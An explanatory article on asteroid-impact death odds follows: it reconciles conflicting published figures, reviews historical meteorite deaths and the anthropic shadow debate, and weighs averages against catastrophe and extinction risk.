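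Explainers can also mix populations when they compare risks. Plait wrote that a person is slightly more likely to be killed by an asteroid than by a terrorist. Harris had counted about 1,000 deaths a year worldwide from international terrorism between 1997 and 2004, which gives lifetime odds of 1 in 75,000, about nine times the asteroid risk of 1 in 700,000. Plait's claim works only with American terrorism figures. Harris's article listed 3.5 American deaths a year from terrorism, leaving out the attacks of September 11, 2001. For 280 million people over 80 years, that gives lifetime odds of 1 in 1 million. Plait probably compared the world average risk from asteroids with the American risk from terrorism.

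An article on Science 2.0 makes several errors in comparing the lifetime risks of dying from lightning and from an asteroid. It gives odds of 1 in 13,000 for lightning and 1 in 1.6 million for an asteroid, and concludes that death by asteroid is 10,000 times less likely, but the ratio between those odds is only about 123. The asteroid odds are Nelson's for local impacts alone. The lightning odds look like the chance of being struck, since Howard gives 1 in 135,000 for being killed, and about nine in ten people who are struck survive.

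Correcting all of this reverses the answer. With Howard's odds for lightning and both of Nelson's odds for impacts, an asteroid is almost twice as likely as lightning to kill someone. Those impact odds use the background risk, however, and with the National Research Council's residual risk, lightning is about seven times as likely as an asteroid to kill someone.

### The altered copy of the 1994 table

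The Planetary Society's reprint of Chapman and Morrison's table credits *Nature* but gives asteroids odds of 1 in 40,000. Another copy, in Nelson's early notes, gives 1 in 20,000, the same as for plane crashes. The two copies give identical odds for cars, murder, fire, floods and tornadoes. The companion chapter and the 1994 press coverage also give 1 in 20,000 for asteroids, so the changed figure is the one in the reprint.

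The new figure of 1 in 40,000 likely comes from the article's own calculation, which gives the same odds by assuming that an impact kills a quarter of humanity once in a million years and that a lifetime lasts 100 years. It was probably not a typing error, because the asteroid line is in the correct place for that value, between floods at 1 in 30,000 and tornadoes at 1 in 60,000. The main difference from the 1994 estimate is that the assumed interval between impacts is twice as long.

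### The figures on a common basis

The table converts the published odds to the chance of death over 80 years. For the 1994 estimate, this gives 1 in 19,000, whereas using its unrounded death toll would give 1 in 21,000. The Petzold row corrects for his double counting. Where a source gives odds for a "lifetime" without specifying the number of years, the table shows them unchanged.

| Quoted odds | Source | Impacts covered | Period | Type of risk | Odds over 80 years |
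|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | The Globe and Mail | Global, killing everyone | 50 years | Background | 1 in 3,750 |
| 1 in 20,000 | Morrison and colleagues | All sizes | 75 years | Background | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | The Planetary Society | Global | 100 years | Background | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 75,000 | Howard | Global | Lifetime | Background | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1 in 156,000 | Briefly | Over 140 m, killing 1 in 1,000 | 71 years | Background | 1 in 138,000 |
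| 1 in 250,000 | *Odds of Death by Asteroid?* | All sizes, most optimistic case | Probably a lifetime | Background | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 in 700,000 | Slate | All sizes | Lifetime | Residual | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1 in 1.5 million | Slate | Extinction only | 70 years | Background | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1 in 1.6 million | Howard | Local | Lifetime | Background | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 20 million | Petzold | All sizes, rarity counted twice | 80 years | Background | 1 in 59,000 |
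| 1 in 40 million | Discover | Tunguska-sized | 50 years | Background | 1 in 25 million |
| 1 in 75 million | The World | All sizes | 1 year | Residual | 1 in 935,000 |

The odds of 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 75 million differ by a factor of more than 100 as quoted, but by only about a third when both are converted to the same 80-year period. The odds for Tunguska-sized impacts remain far from the rest after conversion because they leave out larger asteroids, which cause most of the expected deaths.

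### How to check a quoted figure

A reader can test any such number by asking which event it describes, what period it covers, which population it applies to, and whether it dates from before or after the surveys. Many articles leave out at least one of these, but the number itself often gives the answer. Dividing the population by N, and then by the number of years, gives the deaths per year that the odds imply:

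deaths per year = P / (N × T)

For impacts of all sizes, a result between about 1,000 and 3,000 points to a background risk, and one between about 60 and 200 points to a residual risk. A result near 1 suggests that someone has quoted annual odds as lifetime odds, while a result in the hundreds of thousands suggests that someone has quoted lifetime odds as annual odds.

Syfy's 2014 article, for example, gives odds of 1 in 700,000 and does not mention surveys. For 7.2 billion people with 80-year lifespans, those odds imply about 130 deaths a year, so the figure must already exclude the asteroids known to miss Earth.

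## Is an average a good description of a risk made of rare disasters?

Average deaths per year are useful for comparing asteroids with other dangers and for planning searches, but they are a poor guide to any one lifetime. According to the figures in the 2003 NASA study, about 95 in every 100 lifetimes pass without an asteroid's blast killing anyone on Earth. Most of the expected deaths come from impacts so rare that no civilization has experienced one.

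### How the deaths are spread over time

The National Research Council estimates that an object over 1 kilometer across hits Earth once every 700,000 years on average. The chance of at least one such impact in a 75-year lifetime is therefore 75/700,000, or about 1 in 9,000. This is the background risk, before accounting for any survey. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and adds the chance that no such impact happened anywhere on Earth in the past 10,000 years.

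| Diameter of at least | Chance of an impact in 75 years | Chance of no impact in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 27 | Less than 1% |
| 140 m | 1 in 400 | 72% |
| 300 m | 1 in 1,300 | 90% |
| 1 km | 1 in 9,300 | 99% |
| 5 km | 1 in 400,000 | 99.97% |
| 10 km | 1 in 1.3 million | 99.99% |

Harris's short calculation gives 1,290 deaths a year, or about 97,000 in a 75-year lifetime. Impacts that happen at most once in 2 million years account for 83% of these deaths, but only about one lifetime in 26,000 includes such an impact. The other lifetimes average about 17,000 deaths, and most of them have none.

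The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson compared asteroids with air crashes to explain the problem. At 100 deaths a year, crashes would kill a billion people in 10 million years, and an asteroid able to kill a billion people is likely to hit in the same period (Tyson, in *Coming Attractions*). The two risks are equal only over a period that long. His numbers are an illustration, since his own table has a 2-kilometer asteroid hitting every million years.

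Even 10 million years is a short sample for impacts this rare. If one happens every 2 million years on average, we would expect five in that time, but three or eight would not be surprising. The death toll could easily be 40% below the long-run average or 60% above it.

Averages work better for other natural disasters because large ones happen more often. Morrison and colleagues counted eight disasters between 1900 and 1985 that each killed between 100,000 and 2 million people, about one every ten years, while impacts that deadly are thousands of years apart.

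Most other disasters also have an upper limit. Rock can store only so much strain before it breaks, which limits earthquakes, and air can hold only so much moisture, which limits floods. The largest volcanic eruptions might affect the climate as much as an asteroid up to 1 kilometer wide, but Morrison and colleagues knew of no other natural disaster that could kill a large share of humanity. Some comets are more than 100 kilometers across, although none of those now comes near Earth. A century of death records is therefore a reasonable sample of the danger from earthquakes but leaves out nearly all of the danger from impacts.

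### Has a falling space rock ever killed anyone?

Historians have reports of deaths from meteorites but no confirmed case. According to the educational series EarthDate, they want adequate documentation of the death and physical evidence of the meteorite. Old Chinese reports don't meet this standard. One describes a "shooting star" that made a wall collapse and killed 10 people in the year 616, and another describes an "iron rain" that killed people and animals in Yunnan in 1341.

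The largest reported death toll comes from Ch'ing-yang in northern China, where chronicles describe stones falling like rain in 1490 and killing more than 10,000 people. The official history of the Ming dynasty mentions the event but not the number of deaths, and no meteorites from it are known to survive. The stones may have been hail, or the number may be exaggerated.

The best-documented death from a meteorite happened at Sulaymaniyah, in what is now Iraq. *Earliest evidence of a death and injury by a meteorite* (Unsalan and colleagues, 2020) reports on three Ottoman Turkish manuscripts that describe how a meteorite killed one man and paralyzed another on August 22, 1888. (EarthDate gives August 10, the same day in the Julian calendar.) A fireball exploded at about 8:30 in the evening, and stones fell on a hillside for about ten minutes. The stones also damaged crops, and the governor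 reported the event to the sultan, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Officials sent a piece of stone to the capital with one of the letters, but archivists have not found the stone. The news article *Terrible luck* (2020) explains that without a sample, the researchers could not say whether the stones were meteorites. In Discover's *A Meteorite Killed a Man in Iraq in 1888, Historic Records Suggest*, Mark Boslough called the story compelling but would not call it "proof". Lindley Johnson of NASA found it credible. More cases may turn up, because archivists are still digitizing and translating Ottoman documents.

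Accounts that researchers collected years later suggest that the 1908 Tunguska explosion killed up to three people, but no official record confirms this. Very few people lived in the area.

Tyson wrote in the 1990s that asteroids had killed about two dozen people in the past 400 years. He gave no source, and the number is hard to reconcile with there being no confirmed deaths.

### What an almost empty record can test

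The models predict a record with few or no deaths. In the 2003 NASA study, an impact on land kills at least one person about every 1,500 years. At that rate, a complete record of the past 500 years would have a 72% chance of containing no such impact.

The record can still reveal large errors in the estimated rate of small impacts. If deadly blasts were ten times as frequent as estimated, the chance of none in 500 years would be about 4%. Gaps in the record weaken this test, because people may not have written about an explosion over a remote area, or the document may be lost.

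Even if accurate, the reported toll at Ch'ing-yang would not contradict the models. By the NASA study's estimate, impacts that kill more than 10,000 people happen about once every 3,400 years, so the chance of at least one since 1490 is about 1 in 7.

It is also unsurprising that no impact has destroyed a city. Morrison and colleagues concluded that impacts like Tunguska would probably not have destroyed even one city in 10,000 years. If such an impact happens every 300 years and destroys 700 square kilometers, the area their rule gives, about 33 of them would destroy a total of 23,000 square kilometers in that time. That is less than 0.005% of Earth's surface. Even if 1,000 cities had existed for the whole period, the chance that any of them had been hit would be only about 5%.

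The models cover fairly large objects, so they omit deaths like the one at Sulaymaniyah, in which a stone that may come from a much smaller object hits one person. Such deaths are so rare that including them would hardly change the total.

Written history is too short to test the estimated rate of large impacts. If objects over 1 kilometer across hit every 700,000 years on average, the chance of none in 10,000 years is 99%. If they hit ten times as often, the chance is still 87%. At 100 times the estimated rate, the expected deaths from global catastrophes would also be 100 times higher, but there would still be a 24% chance of no such impact in all of recorded history.

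The next deadly impact may not resemble past ones. A small, local impact is by far the most likely, but the National Research Council warned against assuming that the next event will be the most likely kind when the sample is small and the less likely outcomes are so much worse.

### Could survival hide the worst impacts?

Geological evidence covers a far longer period than written history, but it may also be biased, because people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that anyone who estimates the rate of deadly catastrophes from such a past will underestimate it.

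They illustrated the effect with a simple model. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Some of the possible histories that include the catastrophe end with nobody alive to study them. Among the histories that do have survivors, the share that include the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is always less than P if the catastrophe can cause extinction. Dividing P by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

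(1 − P + PQ) / Q

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe has a probability P of 0.5, and the chance that humans survive it, Q, is 0.1. Only 1 in 11 of the histories with survivors includes the catastrophe, so its true probability is 5.5 times its frequency in those histories. For very rare catastrophes, the factor approaches 1/Q, which is 10 here. If nobody could survive, Q is zero and the factor is infinite. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical evidence should give us no confidence about the rate of events that would certainly cause extinction.

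The effect is negligible for most impacts that matter to a person's risk. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the impact of a 1-kilometer asteroid, the factor is 1.01. It could be large for a 10-kilometer asteroid, but such impacts cause only 65 of Harris's 1,290 deaths a year. If 10-kilometer impacts were really ten times as frequent, total deaths would rise by 45%, and the lifetime odds would go from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 40,000.

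Ćirković and colleagues looked for the bias by plotting Earth's craters by size and age. They found almost no large, young craters, with Chicxulub as the clear exception. They also noted that life can take tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, so an impact could prevent people from evolving even long afterward.

The pattern fits their argument, but chance alone would produce a similar one. If 10-kilometer objects hit once every 100 million years on average, there is a 99% chance that none hit in the past million years, whether or not our ancestors could have survived an impact.

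### Evidence from the Moon and from telescopes

Lunar craters avoid the problem, because an impact on the Moon doesn't kill anyone on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues agreed that these craters should help in theory, but noted that scientists could not precisely date a large number of them and that most of the big ones formed in an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

The younger lunar plains, which record about 3 billion years of impacts, avoid the second obstacle but have too few large craters. The Moon receives about a twentieth as many impacts as Earth, so if a 10-kilometer object hits Earth every 100 million years, one hits the Moon about every 2 billion years. The whole Moon would have received one or two since the plains formed.

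Telescope surveys are a better solution, because the number of asteroids now in orbit does not depend on whether our ancestors survived earlier impacts. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that direct searches had become more important than craters for estimating the danger, and they saw only a faint possibility that the searches had missed a large group of dark objects. Current impact rates come mainly from these searches, so the bias has little effect on published odds even if the argument is right.

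### Is there a bias at all?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the bias does not exist. He reasons that our survival is evidence about the rate of catastrophes, since we would probably not be here if they were frequent and usually fatal.

If people look back on 11 periods and find one catastrophe, the observed rate is 1 in 11. But if humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each catastrophe, the true rate might be 1 in 2, as in the example above.

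If the true rate is 1 in 2, the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14%. If it is 1 in 11, the chance is 39%, about 280 times as high. Among histories with survivors, exactly one catastrophe is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But 280 divided by four is 70, so the evidence as a whole still favors the lower rate by about 70 to 1. The best estimate is the observed rate, with no correction.

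Thomas compares this to tossing a coin next to a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog never barks, its silence suggests that there were few heads, but someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. In a 2005 article that Thomas quotes, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that observers would find themselves on a lucky planet however often catastrophes happened. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence of a low rate of catastrophes, and Thomas argues that a human who knows the same facts about Earth's history should reach the same conclusion.

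Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree with the part of this argument that depends on how people should reason from their own existence. His reply is convincing for the simple model, because the calculation by Ćirković and colleagues leaves out the evidence that survival provides. But the geological record is still small, and a record with one or two very large impacts gives only a rough rate even if it has no bias.

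### The case against the average

The risk researcher Norman Fenton considers the average close to meaningless. In *Nonsensical probabilities about asteroid risk* (2011), he criticized a newspaper article that put the odds of being killed by a space rock at 1 in 600,000. With 7 billion people, these odds imply that about 12,000 people then alive would die this way. Fenton objected that this outcome is unlikely, since the number will almost certainly be close to zero but could be in the billions.

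He compared the figure to the average height of a group made up of Arnold Schwarzenegger and a thousand ants. He put this average at 3 inches, a height that nobody in the group has. (It would actually be well under an inch, which makes the point even better.)

Fenton suspected that the chance of an object large enough to cause massive loss of life hitting Earth in the next 50 years was also close to 1 in 600,000. The chance that one of the roughly 30 asteroids over 1.5 kilometers still undiscovered in 2010 would hit within 50 years was about 1 in 440,000, close to his guess.

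This kind of figure is easier to interpret than an average, but it depends heavily on what counts as a large object. In 2011, NASA estimated that about 70 asteroids over 1 kilometer were undiscovered. Using a 1-kilometer cutoff instead of 1.5 kilometers raises the chance to about 1 in 190,000. The figure also excludes impacts by smaller objects and doesn't show how many people would die.

Nugent and colleagues also object to averaging, because small objects that cause only local damage greatly outnumber large ones that could affect the whole world, and a single average hides this difference. They add that estimates often ignore how people would respond. A successful evacuation could save most of those in danger from a small impact, but it could not protect people from a worldwide famine. A single average therefore combines deaths that governments could prevent at short notice with deaths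 they could not.

### The case for the average

The National Research Council knew about these problems but still considered the average an objective way to make rough comparisons. Sharks kill a few people every year, while a large asteroid might kill a billion people once in millions of years. Comparing the two dangers requires some kind of average. The Council intended the comparison to be accurate only to within a factor of about ten, so it can show that traffic kills far more people than asteroids, but not whether asteroids or lightning kill more.

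The average is also useful for deciding which asteroids to look for. Before the Spaceguard Survey, objects above the global catastrophe threshold caused most of the expected deaths, so finding them first made sense. Once astronomers had found most of them, the 2003 study's risk estimates for smaller objects peaked at about 300 to 400 meters. The study's team used the residual risk to set the next goal of finding 90% of the objects over 140 meters.

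The most likely outcome is useless for deciding which asteroids to search for, because the most likely number of deaths in the next 50 years is zero for asteroids of every size. A planner who considered only that number would not search for any of them.

The physicist Adrian Kent defended expected deaths as a measure of risk in a debate about whether a particle-collider experiment could destroy Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the risk was less than 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so none should accept this risk either. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication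 "absurd".

Kent considered expected deaths a minimum measure of how bad a risk is. Most people would pay to avoid a small chance of a terrible loss, which is why they buy insurance. He also assumed that losing a million lives at once is at least as bad as losing a million lives separately. If both assumptions are right, a small chance of a catastrophe is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its expected deaths. By this reasoning, the Council's 91 deaths a year would understate how bad the asteroid risk is.

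Morrison and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often respond to very large losses of life much as they do to somewhat smaller ones. People also tend to take precautions against likely events rather than severe ones. But dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe all make a danger seem worse to the public, and all three apply to a large impact.

In the survey of Oregon students that Morrison and colleagues report, asteroids ranked 14th of 24 hazards for risk to the American public, above floods but below hurricanes. By expected deaths, hurricanes should have ranked below asteroids, since they killed an average of 27 Americans a year between 1966 and 1989, compared with about 150 expected deaths a year from impacts. The students may have rated hurricanes as riskier because they happen every year.

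An average is useful for ranking dangers and planning asteroid searches, but it is misleading as a forecast. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by also giving the chance of a large impact and the number of people it might kill.

### Personal death, global catastrophe and extinction

Published estimates also describe outcomes of very different severity. The table compares background estimates for one person's death, a global catastrophe and human extinction.

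| Outcome | Source | Chance per year | Chance in 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given person dies in an impact | Morrison and colleagues | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| More than a quarter of humanity dies | Morrison and colleagues | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Everyone dies | Morrison and colleagues | Less than 1 in 100 million | Less than 1 in 1.3 million |
| Everyone dies | Kent | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 13 million |

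By these figures, a person is about three times as likely to be alive during a global catastrophe as to die in an impact, because most people would survive the catastrophe. A death count doesn't include the years of hunger and disorder that the survivors might face.

A global catastrophe need not end civilization. Morrison and colleagues thought an impact just above their threshold for one would probably destabilize modern civilization but would not threaten the human species. They did not estimate how likely a complete or permanent collapse would be.

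They associated extinction with impacts at least as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. In the near future, only a comet could cause an impact that large.

Kent took the rate of 10-kilometer impacts, 1 in 100 million a year, from Chapman and Morrison's 1994 paper, so his estimate is not independent of theirs. The lower end of his range allows for some people surviving. Nobody knows how likely that is, so the factor of ten is a guess.

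In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 kilometers across at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. He puts it at less than 1 in 150 million in the next century, because astronomers have found almost all asteroids of that size. For asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometers, the chance is 1 in 6,000 in an average century and 1 in 120,000 in the next. These are the chances of an impact, which people might survive.

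Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million. This equals 1 in 100 million a year, the top of Kent's range, but it measures something different. An existential catastrophe includes any disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential, even if some people survive. Unlike Kent's estimate, Ord's also takes account of what surveys have found.

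Humanity's long survival is a weak check on all these numbers. Thomas describes a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, who used the species' age of about 200,000 years to estimate the risk of extinction from all natural causes. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. The chance would be 82% at a risk of 1 in a million a year and 99.8% at 1 in 100 million, so humanity's survival does little to help researchers tell such small risks apart.

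Some physicists have judged their own experiments by an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Kent objected that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk is not fixed.

### How future generations change the ranking

In Morrison and colleagues' estimate, impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs account for only about 50 of the 3,300 expected deaths a year. But for those who also count the loss of future generations, extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity, because the survivors can have descendants.

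Kent made a rough estimate of the difference. He assumed a population of 10 billion, an average lifespan of 100 years and another billion years in which people could live on Earth:

10 billion × 1 billion / 100 = 10¹⁷ lives

This is 10 million times the number of people alive at any one time. With an extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year, the lowest in Kent's range, impacts would prevent an average of 100 million future lives a year. The 3,300 deaths a year among living people would be negligible in comparison.

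Judging how much extinction contributes to the risk does not require an exact estimate of how long humanity will last. If population and lifespan stay the same, about 100 million people will be born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another 33,000 years, an extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year means an expected loss of 3,300 future lives a year. Anyone who expects a longer future and values future lives as much as present ones should therefore consider extinction the larger part of the risk.

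Many people don't accept that last condition. Kent valued future lives equally and pointed out that British radiation guidelines protect future people at least as well as those alive today. But the guidelines concern harm to people who will exist, and don't imply that it is a loss if people are never born. Kent admitted that it is difficult to say who would bear the loss from extinction, since people who never exist cannot miss their lives.

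He suggested that readers could test their own view more simply by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on the people who would come later. Someone who answers no has little reason to give extra weight to the largest impacts.

People who care about the distant future still have reason to worry about smaller global catastrophes. Morrison and colleagues estimate that one such catastrophe happens every 500,000 years. If one in 100 led to a permanent collapse of civilization, the chance of that collapse would be 1 in 50 million a year, twice the highest extinction risk in Kent's range. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share, so it is unclear whether the largest impacts or the more frequent ones are the greater threat to future generations.
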